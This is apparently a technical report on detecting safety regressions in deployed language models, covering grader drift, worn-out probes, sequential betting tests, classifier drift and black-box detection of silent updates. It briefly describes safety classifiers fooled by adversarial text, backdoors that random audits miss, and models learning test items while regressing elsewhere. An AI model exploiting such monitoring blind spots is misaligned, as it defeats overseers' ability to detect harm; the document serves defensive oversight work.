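When a comparison finds no regression, the tester should report how large a regression could still be there. Kaplan does this with an *equivalence bound*. The tester calculates the 90% margin of error around the measured difference and takes whichever end is further from zero. (The usual margin is 95%, but this method tests separately for a rise and a fall, each at the 5% level.)

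For Qwen at the 75% dose with reasoning on, the interval ran from a 0.9-point fall in failures to a 2.9-point rise, so the bound is 2.9 points. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, Kaplan also found no statistically clear change, but the bound was 9.2 points. Given the steady rise at higher doses, the 4.7-point rise measured at the 25% dose was probably real, but the battery was too small to confirm it.

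A bound is most useful if the tester has already decided how large a change is acceptable. In the earlier study, Kaplan set the limit at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before running the experiment, but in the later one he calculated the bounds afterwards. A monitor should set the limit in advance, using the operator's own threshold. If the operator can't tolerate a five-point rise, a test that gives a bound of nine points was too small, and its result shouldn't be called a pass.

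The bound also applies only to the configuration that the tester ran. At the 75% dose, the bound of 2.9 points was correct with reasoning on, but there was a 30-point regression with reasoning off.

### Which configurations to test

Turning reasoning off can make a model more or less safe, so a monitor has to test the settings that users get, including shortened reasoning if the product offers it. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared reasoning on and off in ten models that offer both, and found that on ordinary harmful requests the models tended to be less safe when they reasoned at length. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) also found that more reasoning made models easier to attack.

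The system prompt also affects test results. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A test with that prompt measures the chat product, while a test without it is closer to what a developer gets through the API. Running both also helps the monitor see where to look for the cause if the results start to diverge.

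Filters can make a model's own behaviour impossible to measure. Naphade tested 14 models with 2,680 prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received perfect safety scores because the companies' API filters had blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters worked, but the scores would stay perfect even if the underlying models became much less safe. A monitor should record blocked prompts separately from refusals.

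The rule for handling unfinished answers also needs to stay fixed. Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen models often used up their token limit before answering. The version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of probes. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. A later experiment suggested that the longest reasoning showed more of the damage, so discarding it probably made the models look a little safer than they were.

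Even the choice of server may matter. The unmodified Qwen's results varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. Different machines can round numbers slightly differently, and in the earlier study this made the same model's answers diverge after a few hundred tokens, even with random sampling off. But the 3 points may not reflect a real difference in safety. In one comparison, a gap of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan removed replies based on a misreading of the question.

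Testers who control the servers can avoid the problem by running both versions on the same server. For other testers, any 3-point change that coincides with a change of server may be due to the server rather than the model. Kaplan's bound of 2.9 points at the 75% dose doesn't allow for this variation, so a cautious reader might double the bound.

### Why one overall score hides regressions

Before the main study, Kaplan ran a broader set of tests covering seven behaviours on the version of Qwen trained entirely on harmful answers. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and by about 16 on oversight, where the drop was only borderline.

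An overall score almost inevitably obscures large drops in a few behaviours, because it averages them with the rest. If all seven behaviours count equally, drops of 18 and 16 points in two of them lower the overall score by only about 5 points. Judging by its margin of error, that run could reliably detect only overall changes of at least 7 or 8 points.

Combining tests that measure opposite problems is even worse. *SSP-Bench* (2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages several safety tests. One of them, XSTest, penalises models for refusing harmless requests, and its scores tended to fall as scores on the other tests rose. If an update makes a model refuse more of everything, the gain on one kind of test can cancel the loss on the other, hiding both changes in the average.

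Reporting each behaviour separately fixes this, but it also makes an alarming result more likely to appear by chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new stems for the two behaviours that had moved. Self-interest dropped by 12 points on the new stems, compared with 18 on the original ones. Some shrinkage is normal when a tester picks out the largest of several changes, so it's worth confirming a surprising result on new probes before acting on it.

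Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping tests by the risks of a particular product. In their small trial with coding prompts, database and login functions stayed mostly stable across Claude versions, while structured data output got worse. They do not specify how large a drop in one group should block an update. For safety tests, the operator can start with how many extra unsafe answers it would tolerate, which can differ by behaviour.

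### When the grader changes

An updated grader can make an unchanged system look less safe. If the update makes the grader more lenient, it can hide a real regression, which is worse because nobody will investigate.

Graders change a lot between versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 language models as graders of student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. All five version changes shifted the average score, by up to 13% of the scale. One grader also became unavailable partway through the study, so pinning a version isn't a permanent solution.

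The best check is to keep every answer and have the current grader rescore the old ones. Suppose a grader marked 50 of 1,000 answers unsafe in January and 80 of 1,000 new answers unsafe in June. The tester then has June's grader score January's answers. If it still marks about 50 of them unsafe, the system has changed. If it marks 80, the grader has become stricter, and that explains the whole rise.

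This check costs little, and it works even after the company has retired the January model. It is also much more sensitive than the original comparison because reusing the same answers removes the model's randomness. If Kaplan's grader randomly changed its labels on 1.5% of 600 stored replies, about nine labels would flip, and most of the flips would cancel out. A three-point shift in strictness would move about 18 labels in the same direction.

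The tester should compare the totals and also count how many labels changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three changes of grader on research proposals and found different kinds of failure. A new Qwen version mostly gave higher scores, which a tester could correct for. A new Mistral version still wrote specific comments about each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no correction to the scores could recover the differences among those proposals.

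A new grader can also mark different answers as bad than the old one did, even if the average score barely changes. In that case, Zhang and Yang advise rescoring everything with the new grader. They found that about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples were enough to tell which kind of failure had occurred.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built this check into continuous monitoring. The grader scores new answers as they arrive, and after every few it also scores one from a fixed set that people have already labelled. A change in the system can't affect the grader's scores on the fixed set, so a shift in those scores must come from the grader. With 200 fixed examples, the method correctly identified the grader as the source in all 60 simulated runs that used a real version change. On a second set of data, it did so in 50 of 60 runs and raised no alarm in the other 10.

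Using too few fixed examples can produce misleading results. With only 50 examples, scored less often, Li's method missed the same version change in 56 of 60 runs. When Li simulated a larger shift towards strictness, the method wrongly attributed the shift to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the main monitor raised its alarm before the fixed examples had provided enough evidence. A company that relied on this result might have withdrawn a good model.

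None of these three studies graded safety, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model refused may be more stable than an essay score. But the same confusion can arise whenever a developer improves its scoring. After release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered a published score on a web research test from 74.72% to 74.01% because an improved check for cheating had caught nine more answers. The model had not changed. Anthropic explained this in a changelog; without that explanation, an outsider could have mistaken the correction for a small regression.

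Old answers can't show whether the grader misjudges a new model's style, so people need to label a sample of the new answers too.

### When the probes wear out

A battery can also become less useful while the grader stays the same. If its probes enter a model's training data, the model may learn to refuse those requests while complying more often with similar ones. The failure rate on the battery then stays low even though the model has regressed. Kaplan's harmful requests are especially likely to enter training data because they come from a public collection.

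Keeping the probes private helps, but perhaps not completely. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) offers the plausible hypothesis that models may improve on a test just by learning its format, without ever seeing the questions. Private probes also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's results.

There is little agreement about when to replace a fixed set of tests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, point out that safety benchmarks have no equivalent of ordinary software's version numbers and retirement notices. They interviewed five people who build such benchmarks. Those working in industry said they relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback for safety decisions instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but companies have an incentive to prefer internal tests, which they can keep private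 and update whenever they like.

Probes also become less useful when models get too good at them. OpenAI said in its GPT-5 safety report that its standard test of disallowed requests no longer gave a useful signal because recent models handled it almost perfectly. It planned to replace the test with harder conversations that resemble real use.

Harder probes make regressions easier to detect. Suppose an update multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by 1.5 on every probe. On probes that the model fails half the time, the failure rate rises from 50% to 60%, and a tester would need about 385 probes per version to detect the change. On probes that it fails 5% of the time, the rate rises only to 7.3%, and the tester would need about 1,700 per version. If the model fails once in 1,000 answers, the tester would need about 79,000.

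This seems to conflict with Kaplan's finding that the battery was most precise where Qwen did best. Answers near the top of the scale vary less, so a small change is easier to detect, but the same underlying damage also produces a smaller change. Kaplan tried a second grader that scored answers from 1 to 7, hoping to detect partial changes, but its scores also clustered at the top. With reasoning on, 97% of the answers from the version trained on correct advice scored 7.

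The failure rate on hard probes is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get unsafe answers. A monitor could use hard probes to detect a change and then use more typical requests to estimate the harm.

Choosing hard probes can also create a false improvement. OpenAI built its newer tests around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and some of those failures may have been due to chance. Suppose a model fails on each of 1,000 requests 20% of the time, and testers keep the 200 or so that it fails in one run. A second run on those requests will produce only about 40 failures, so the unchanged model will appear much safer. Testers can avoid this by running the old model again on the finished battery and using only the new answers as the baseline.

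Replacing the test prompts breaks the comparison with earlier results. Naphade regenerated an older set of safety prompts and ran both sets on the same models with the same grader. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.03 higher. Anyone who changed prompts between two measurements of DeepSeek would have recorded a regression of 0.20 in an unchanged model, and adjusting for the average difference would have removed less than a third of it.

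The solution is to run the old and new batteries on the same version of the model before retiring the old battery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also recommends preserving a fixed set of items and the rules for generating new ones. A monitor could keep one part of its battery unchanged and replace another part regularly. If failures rise on the new probes but not on the old ones, either the new probes are harder or the model has learned the old ones. Running the previous version of the model on the new probes would show which.

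### Looking for changes nobody expected

A fixed set of tests can't detect a change in behaviour that its designers didn't think to test for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tried to find such changes automatically.

Their program gives the old and new models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, for example that the new model agrees more readily. A second language model receives this description and unlabelled answers to other prompts, and judges which model each answer resembles. The program keeps the description only if these judgements separate the two models better than chance, after allowing for the number of descriptions it tested.

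To check the method, Pope and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personalities and searched for the difference using prompts on other topics. They ran the search four times for each personality, and every time at least one description matched the hidden instruction. Requiring only one match is a generous standard, since each search could produce up to 35 descriptions, but on average 65% of the topics produced a match.

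They then tried the method on real changes. When they compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, the program confirmed differences in about 108 of 135 topics. Editing particular facts in a model is a much narrower change, but it still produced confirmed differences in about 41 of the 135. These differences were often subtle. Given one answer from each model, the second language model correctly identified which was which about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

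Most such differences have nothing to do with safety, so a person still has to decide which ones matter. The method is also unlikely to find rare failures. If a new model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, the 20 examples for a topic have only a 2% chance of including it. The method is most useful for suggesting what to test next. If it shows that a new version is more willing to defer to users who claim expertise, the tester can write 30 stems about false claims of expertise and measure how much the failure rate has risen.

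## Repeating the tests while controlling false alarms

A team with a working test battery will want to run it often, because a regression does harm from the day it starts. But frequent repetition of an ordinary statistical test produces many false alarms. Suppose a tester makes a fresh comparison every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the model never changes. The chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year the tester should expect about 18 false alarms for each behaviour, or about 365 across 20 behaviours. A team that has investigated dozens of false alarms is likely to dismiss an alarm caused by a real regression.

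Retesting a rolling window of recent answers has the same problem. Li tried this common practice on a grader's scores, retesting after every new answer, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed. In 60 runs that contained a change, 16 of the alarms came before it.

The simplest remedy is to make each daily test stricter. If each test has a 0.014% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year stays below 5%. But each test uses only that day's results, so a small regression could last all year without triggering an alarm.

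### Betting that the model will fail

A different kind of test adds up the evidence from each probe and stays valid however often the tester checks the results. It works like a series of bets. A sceptic starts with $1 and, before each probe, bets some of it that the answer will be unsafe. The operator tolerates a failure rate of 1%, so the sceptic gets the odds that would be fair at exactly 1%, and a $1 stake wins $99. If the model fails 1% of the time or less, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence that the failure rate is above 1%.

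The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 how unlikely it is to get rich in such a game by luck. A bettor who can't borrow, and whose bets are fair or worse, has at most a chance α of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α. If Wₜ is the bettor's wealth after t probes, and W₀ = 1, then *Ville's inequality* is:

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

A bettor who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, because with a higher chance they could stop there and leave with more than $1 on average. So a tester who raises the alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whether they check once a year or after every answer. Statisticians call the bettor's wealth at a given moment an *e-value* and the running record of it an *e-process*.

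Suppose the true failure rate is now 2%. The best strategy is to stake about 1% of the current wealth on each probe, so that an unsafe answer doubles the wealth and a safe one reduces it by about 1%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99), or about 0.0039 per probe. At that rate, it would take about 765 probes to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0. The actual average is nearer 830, because the last unsafe answer usually carries the wealth past $20. Runs vary a lot, and about one in 15 takes more than 2,000 probes.

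In the earlier table, detecting the same rise by comparing two versions took 2,300 probes per version, but that task was harder because it required measuring both failure rates. A one-off test against a fixed limit of 1% would take about 800 probes for 80% power. Being able to check the results after every answer therefore requires very few extra probes here.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-valuator* that the best bet multiplies the wealth after each answer by that answer's probability under the true rate divided by its probability under the tolerated rate. But the tester doesn't know the true rate. The table shows what happens when the true rate is 2% and the tester designs the bet for another rate.

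| Failure rate the bet is designed for | Average probes until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1,800 |
| 1.5% | 950 |
| 2% | 765 |
| 3% | 1,520 |
| 5% | usually no alarm |

Betting too little delays the alarm, and betting too much can prevent it. The bet designed for a 5% rate of unsafe answers stakes about 4% of the wealth on every probe, so it can lose wealth on safe answers faster than it regains it on unsafe ones. A bad bet never causes extra false alarms, though, because Ville's inequality holds for every betting strategy.

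A tester can hedge by splitting the starting dollar equally among the five bets in the table. The alarm then sounds at the latest when the best bet turns its 20 cents into $20, which takes about 1,180 probes on average. Alternatively, the tester can adjust the bet as answers come in, as long as they fix each stake before seeing the next answer.

The guarantee depends on how the tester chooses the probes. If the tester asks several wordings of one question in a row, a bettor could exploit the correlation between their answers even when the overall failure rate is acceptable. Drawing each probe at random from the whole battery avoids the problem.

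The limit that scores are compared with must also be accurate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, simulated a betting test on unchanged scores, with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%. The test raised false alarms in at most 0.8% of runs when it was given the true average score, but in up to 4.5% when the average was estimated from 500 examples. With 2,000 examples, the figure was at most 2.2%. If a monitor's limit comes from a test at release, that test should therefore be large.

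### Comparing a deployed model with the version that passed

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a betting test that compares two versions of a model. One intended user is a regulator who has certified a model and wants to check that it still behaves the same way, using only the API.

The tester sends each prompt to both versions, and a scorer gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for instance for how toxic it is. A small neural network, φ, turns these scores into a bet. After each pair of answers, the tester multiplies the wealth by:

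[1 + φ(old answer's score) − φ(new answer's score)] / e^ε

The network's output stays between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative. If the versions behave alike, the two φ terms cancel on average and the bettor has no expected gain. If they differ, the network can learn which scores each version produces more often and bet accordingly. Because a bettor who had already seen the result would always win, the network trains only on earlier batches of answers.

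The tolerance, ε, allows for harmless change. Dividing by e^ε slightly reduces the bettor's money on every pair, so a difference of ε or less is not enough to make a profit. Richter and colleagues measure the difference as the largest average gap that a network of this kind could find between the two sets of scores.

The researchers first tested for any change at all, with ε set to zero. They fine-tuned three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each along the way. Perspective API, a public classifier, scored the versions' answers for toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the least-altered versions of Llama in almost 80% of runs. Detecting the change in more heavily altered versions took fewer prompts, often only hundreds.

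Richter and colleagues measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself. In 24 runs per model, each with up to 4,000 prompts, the test raised one false alarm for Llama and none for Gemma or Mistral. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every batch, raised two for Llama, two for Gemma and none for Mistral. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Li's 75% is much better evidence against repeating ordinary tests.

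Next, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a Llama model that other developers had trained to refuse less. They set the test to tolerate a difference as large as the one that new sampling settings produce in an unchanged model, and it still detected the change in all five versions.

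But a tolerance chosen this way can be too large. In a translation test with the larger Llama 3 70B, the tolerance was the change in score from adding worked examples to the prompt. The examples raised the model's score by about half, from 0.079 to 0.121. Because the test treated a change that large as harmless, it found no difference between Llama without the examples and another company's model that scored 0.123.

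When the grader only answers yes or no, the fee can also prevent the test from detecting changes larger than ε. Richter and colleagues argue that the test will eventually detect any such change if the network learns well enough. But suppose the failure rate rises from 5% to 8% and the tester tolerates a rise of two percentage points, so ε is 0.02. Even the best bet grows the wealth by only about 0.4% per pair of answers, while the fee takes 2%, so the wealth shrinks and the alarm will almost never sound.

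Building the tolerance into the odds would be better. The tester could multiply the wealth by 1 + c × (new − old − 0.02), where *new* and *old* are 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and c sets the size of the bet. The best such bet would detect the rise after about 7,000 pairs, compared with about 800 with no tolerance. The test needs more pairs with the tolerance because only one of the rise's three percentage points now counts as a regression.

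A regulator would also need thousands of stored answers from the old version. Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a rare trigger appears in the prompt. A random sample of prompts is unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Tracking many behaviours

A monitor that tracks 20 behaviours with 20 separate bets has 20 chances to raise a false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the bets, so each alarm sounds at $400 instead of $20. Because a winning bettor's wealth grows exponentially, this only doubles the number of probes needed for each behaviour. In the example of a rise from 1% to 2%, the average number of probes increases from about 765 to about 1,530.

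Testing each topic separately is worthwhile despite this drawback. When Li simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, only the separate tests detected it.

As an alternative, Richter and colleagues suggest using a single network to detect any difference between the versions from the scores for all the behaviours. This avoids the correction for multiple tests, but it allows only one tolerance for all the behaviours. An operator that would accept slightly ruder answers but no extra help with weapons still needs separate tests.

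### Finding when a change began

The bets described so far test whether a model has stayed within a limit since monitoring began. They are slow to detect a regression that starts later, because the bettor loses money while the model behaves well. If the model fails on 1% of the first 10,000 probes, the bettor's wealth typically falls below a trillionth of a dollar. If the failure rate then doubles, the bettor has to win back these losses, and the alarm takes about 8,700 more probes instead of 765.

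*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that fixes this. In betting terms, it tops the bettor's money up to $1 whenever it has fallen below that:

Wₜ = Lₜ × max(Wₜ₋₁, 1)

Here Lₜ is the factor by which the latest answer multiplies the money. In the example, it is 2 for an unsafe answer and 0.99 for a safe one. When the alarm sounds, the time of the last top-up is an estimate of when the change began, which the team can compare with the dates of its updates.

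*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends CUSUM to cases where the tester can't describe the exact distribution of scores before or after the change. It also extends the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, an alternative that adds a dollar before every probe instead of topping the money up. The paper recommends Shiryaev–Roberts when the tester can't work out a tighter alarm level for CUSUM, because at the same alarm level it never raises an alarm later than CUSUM.

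These methods give up the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen. A bettor with an endless supply of fresh dollars will eventually reach any target by luck, so the tester can control only how often false alarms occur. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the average number of probes before an alarm when nothing has changed. Shin and colleagues prove that it is at least 1/α if the alarm sounds at a wealth of 1/α. An alarm at $20 guarantees only that the average is at least 20 probes. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms, a team that sends 100 probes a day has to set the alarm at $36,500.

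The higher alarm level increases the *detection delay*, the time or number of probes between the start of a regression and the alarm. The table shows this team's approximate delay when the failure rate rises from 1%, using the best bet for each rise. The last column is for the invented chatbot that receives a million dangerous requests a month.

| Failure rate after the change | Probes until the alarm | Days until the alarm | Extra unsafe answers by then |
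|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 2.5 | 3,400 |
| 2% | 2,700 | 27 | 9,000 |
| 1.5% | 9,600 | 96 | 16,000 |
| 1.2% | 55,000 | 550 | 37,000 |

Smaller regressions do more total harm before anyone notices them. Halving the rise in the rate of unsafe answers halves the number of extra unsafe answers per day, but detection takes roughly four times as long, so the total roughly doubles. Continuous monitoring eventually detects even a small regression, but this can take longer than the model stays in service.

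Making false alarms rarer delays detection only slightly. To have ten years between false alarms instead of one, the team has to set the alarm threshold at 365,000, which lengthens the delay in detecting a rise to 2% from 27 days to 33. Sending more probes shortens the delay much more. With 1,000 a day, the team could detect that rise in about three days and still have a year between false alarms.

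According to Shin and colleagues, a team can also limit the chance of ever having a false alarm by giving later bettors less and less starting money, but the detection delay then grows the longer the monitor has been running. This may be a good tradeoff for a model that will be in service for only a few months.

### Slow changes and moving baselines

Some monitors compare this week's results with those of the past few weeks instead of with a fixed limit. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) recommends fixed limits where normal behaviour is stable, and limits updated from recent results where it drifts naturally. Records of real use drift because people ask about different things during an election or exam season.

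But a moving baseline can hide a slow regression. Suppose a model's failure rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every month, reaching 3.4% after two years. Comparing each month with the one before would require about 160,000 probes a month to detect the first monthly increase reliably, while comparing with the original model would require fewer than 600 probes per version to detect the full two-year increase.

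Security researchers have the same problem with attackers who act gradually. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on quantum encryption links, compares recent measurements with both a moving reference and a fixed one. If an attacker increases the interference slowly enough, the comparison with the moving reference can miss it, but the comparison with the fixed one eventually detects it.

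I see little reason to use a moving baseline for active re-measurement, since the probes don't change with the season. Each version might pass a comparison with the last one while the model gradually became much less safe. This matters most for products that change as often as Cursor's Composer. If a team changes a model's behaviour on purpose, it should reset the baseline openly and keep the old results.

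The length of the window, the period a monitor averages over, also affects which changes it detects. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), short windows are better at detecting sudden changes but can miss gradual ones, while long windows can miss rapid ones. A monitor can use both if its alarm level accounts for them as separate tests.

### Alarms on live conversations

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor deployed models in much the same way, scoring each interaction and raising an alarm when the scores shift. Xie also warns that real interactions are not independent, because users react to the answers they get. A single persistent user could produce a run of unsafe answers that looks like a regression.

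Several 2026 studies apply these methods within a single conversation, to stop a bad answer before it is complete. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a betting test detected more failures than a simple cut-off on a classifier's score. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found that a well-chosen cut-off did about as well as a betting test and raised the alarm earlier.

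The quality of the classifier seems to matter more than the choice between these methods. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, every method caught nearly all the harmful answers when it used a classifier trained for that type of data. Every method caught fewer than 80% of the harmful answers in another set of hostile conversations, where the classifier was the general-purpose Llama Guard.

A simple cut-off works here partly because conversations end, so the tester can collect finished ones, label them and choose a cut-off that gives few false alarms. For a monitor that runs for years, the tester has no similar set of completed runs, so the guarantees of betting tests and CUSUM are more useful.

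### When a safety classifier gets worse

Many companies run a *safety classifier*, a model that scores how dangerous requests or answers are and blocks the worst. It too can become less accurate as people find new ways to phrase requests. Leong points out that a drop in its accuracy from 95% to 80% would go unnoticed because most real traffic is unlabeled.

Leong therefore tested whether a change in the scores could serve as a warning. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with stored scores from harmless traffic, and raises an alarm if the distributions differ too much. In 800 simulated runs with four classifiers, the traffic switched suddenly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, and with 100 scores it took about 40 prompts on average. In 13% of the runs, however, it raised a false alarm, either before the switch or on unchanged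 traffic.

This was an easy test, because almost all the traffic changed at once. It showed only that the traffic had changed, not that the classifier had become less accurate. In a harder test, Leong used 22 harmful prompts with added text that had fooled one of the classifiers. The monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A fooled classifier gives harmful requests the same low scores as harmless ones, so its scores look normal even though it is failing.

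A second classifier can help catch attacks that the first one misses. Of 49 attack prompts that the first classifier scored as safe, 37 produced an unusually large disagreement between it and Llama Guard, and 46 produced one between it and another classifier. But an attacker with full access to two related classifiers fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

Small changes in traffic are also hard to detect. In Leong's simulations, CUSUM could detect harmful prompts after about 930 prompts when they made up 4% of the traffic, while comparing recent scores could detect them only when they made up 20%. It isn't clear that this advantage would hold in practice. When Leong mixed several kinds of harmless traffic, the false-alarm rate for comparing recent scores rose from 4% to 23%, although recalibrating on the mixed traffic brought it down to 3%. For CUSUM, two runs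 of the same experiment gave false-alarm rates of 100% and 7%, and Leong did not resolve the conflict.

A monitor should count missing scores as failures. When Leong used reasoning models as classifiers and limited them to 16 tokens, three of them, including OpenAI's o3, returned no valid score for any of 100 requests because they used up the limit before answering. Software that reads an empty reply as a default score would hide this failure.

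The most direct way to check a classifier is to send it a fixed set of labelled requests every day and apply the same betting test to its mistakes that a tester would apply to the main model's. The fixed set won't include new kinds of requests, so people also have to label a random sample of real traffic. If they label 100 requests a day and accept one false alarm a year, they would need about 27 days to detect a rise in the classifier's error rate from 1% to 2%.

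## Detecting from outside that a model has changed

A company that runs its own model can keep old versions, label real traffic and look up the date of every update. A customer, auditor or regulator usually has only an API and a model name. For them, detecting that the system has changed is much easier than detecting that it has become less safe. Any difference in the output is evidence of a change, while measuring safety requires dangerous requests, a grader and often thousands of answers.

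Company documents rarely show whether the deployed model is the one that was tested for safety. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine AI companies. Seven published safety figures, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" without stating whether this is the same model as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", the version offered in the API. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report.

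### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. One set can come from the API today, and the other from the API last month or from a trusted copy of the model.

In their main experiments, the model continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles about ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. The test measures how similar two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one as much as it resembles another old one. The distance between the two sets is:

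average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

Chance alone will make this distance a little larger or smaller than zero. To find out how much, the tester can repeatedly pool the old and new answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the tester flags a change.

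With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% against two common alterations: storing the weights less precisely to save money, and adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts were not. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, each a Llama model served by a particular company. Each audit cost less than $1, and 11 of the endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

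Published weights made those audits possible. Outsiders can compare a closed model only with a sample collected before the change.

### Reading the model's probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Ordinary output contains only the chosen token. If an update raises a token's probability from 30% to 32%, a tester who counts how often that token appears needs about 8,400 answers from each version to detect the change reliably. If the API returns the probabilities themselves, a few requests can be enough.

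*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for a one-token reply, and requests the logarithms of the probabilities (*log probabilities*) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the calculation. The tester therefore averages each token's log probability over about ten requests, measures how far the averages have moved since an earlier sample, and judges the result by shuffling, as before.

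To find out how small a change this could detect, they built TinyChange, a collection of small open models altered by known amounts. Some had extra fine-tuning, some had part of their weights removed, and others had random noise added. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the chance that a changed model looks more changed than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92 and model equality testing 0.67. Log-probability tracking could detect even a single step of fine-tuning on one example. However, every method had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power and changes the weights much less.

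At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year. Sending the 25 prompts for model equality testing at the same rate costs $146 a year.

The researchers then tracked 189 commercial endpoints hourly over about four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with published weights, where users might expect the most stability. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details and two didn't reply, so the number of real changes is uncertain. The alarm required a jump 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level, which should have prevented most false alarms but may have missed small changes.

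The biggest obstacle is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI also began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which makes each check more expensive.

### Watching inputs where two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), that gets most of this sensitivity from ordinary text. It looks for inputs where the two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability.

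A model gives each possible token a score, and the temperature determines how strongly differences in score affect which token is chosen. At temperature T, a token whose score is g higher than another's is e^(g/T) times as likely to be chosen. Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 51.2% to 48.8%, and detecting the change would take about 25,000 answers from each version. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update makes the split 99.3% to 0.7%, and a handful of answers would be enough to detect it.

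Low temperature helps only when the top tokens are nearly tied. If one token already leads by 2 logits, the model will choose it practically every time before and after the update, so the tester will learn nothing about whether the model changed.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers store scores with limited precision, so close scores can round to the same number. Small fluctuations on the server can also change which of two close scores is higher. As a result, some inputs get different answers when repeated, even at temperature zero, where the answer should always be the same.

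The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial endpoints. The tester then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record the usual mix of answers. In each later check, the tester sends the same five prompts three times each and measures how far the mix has shifted.

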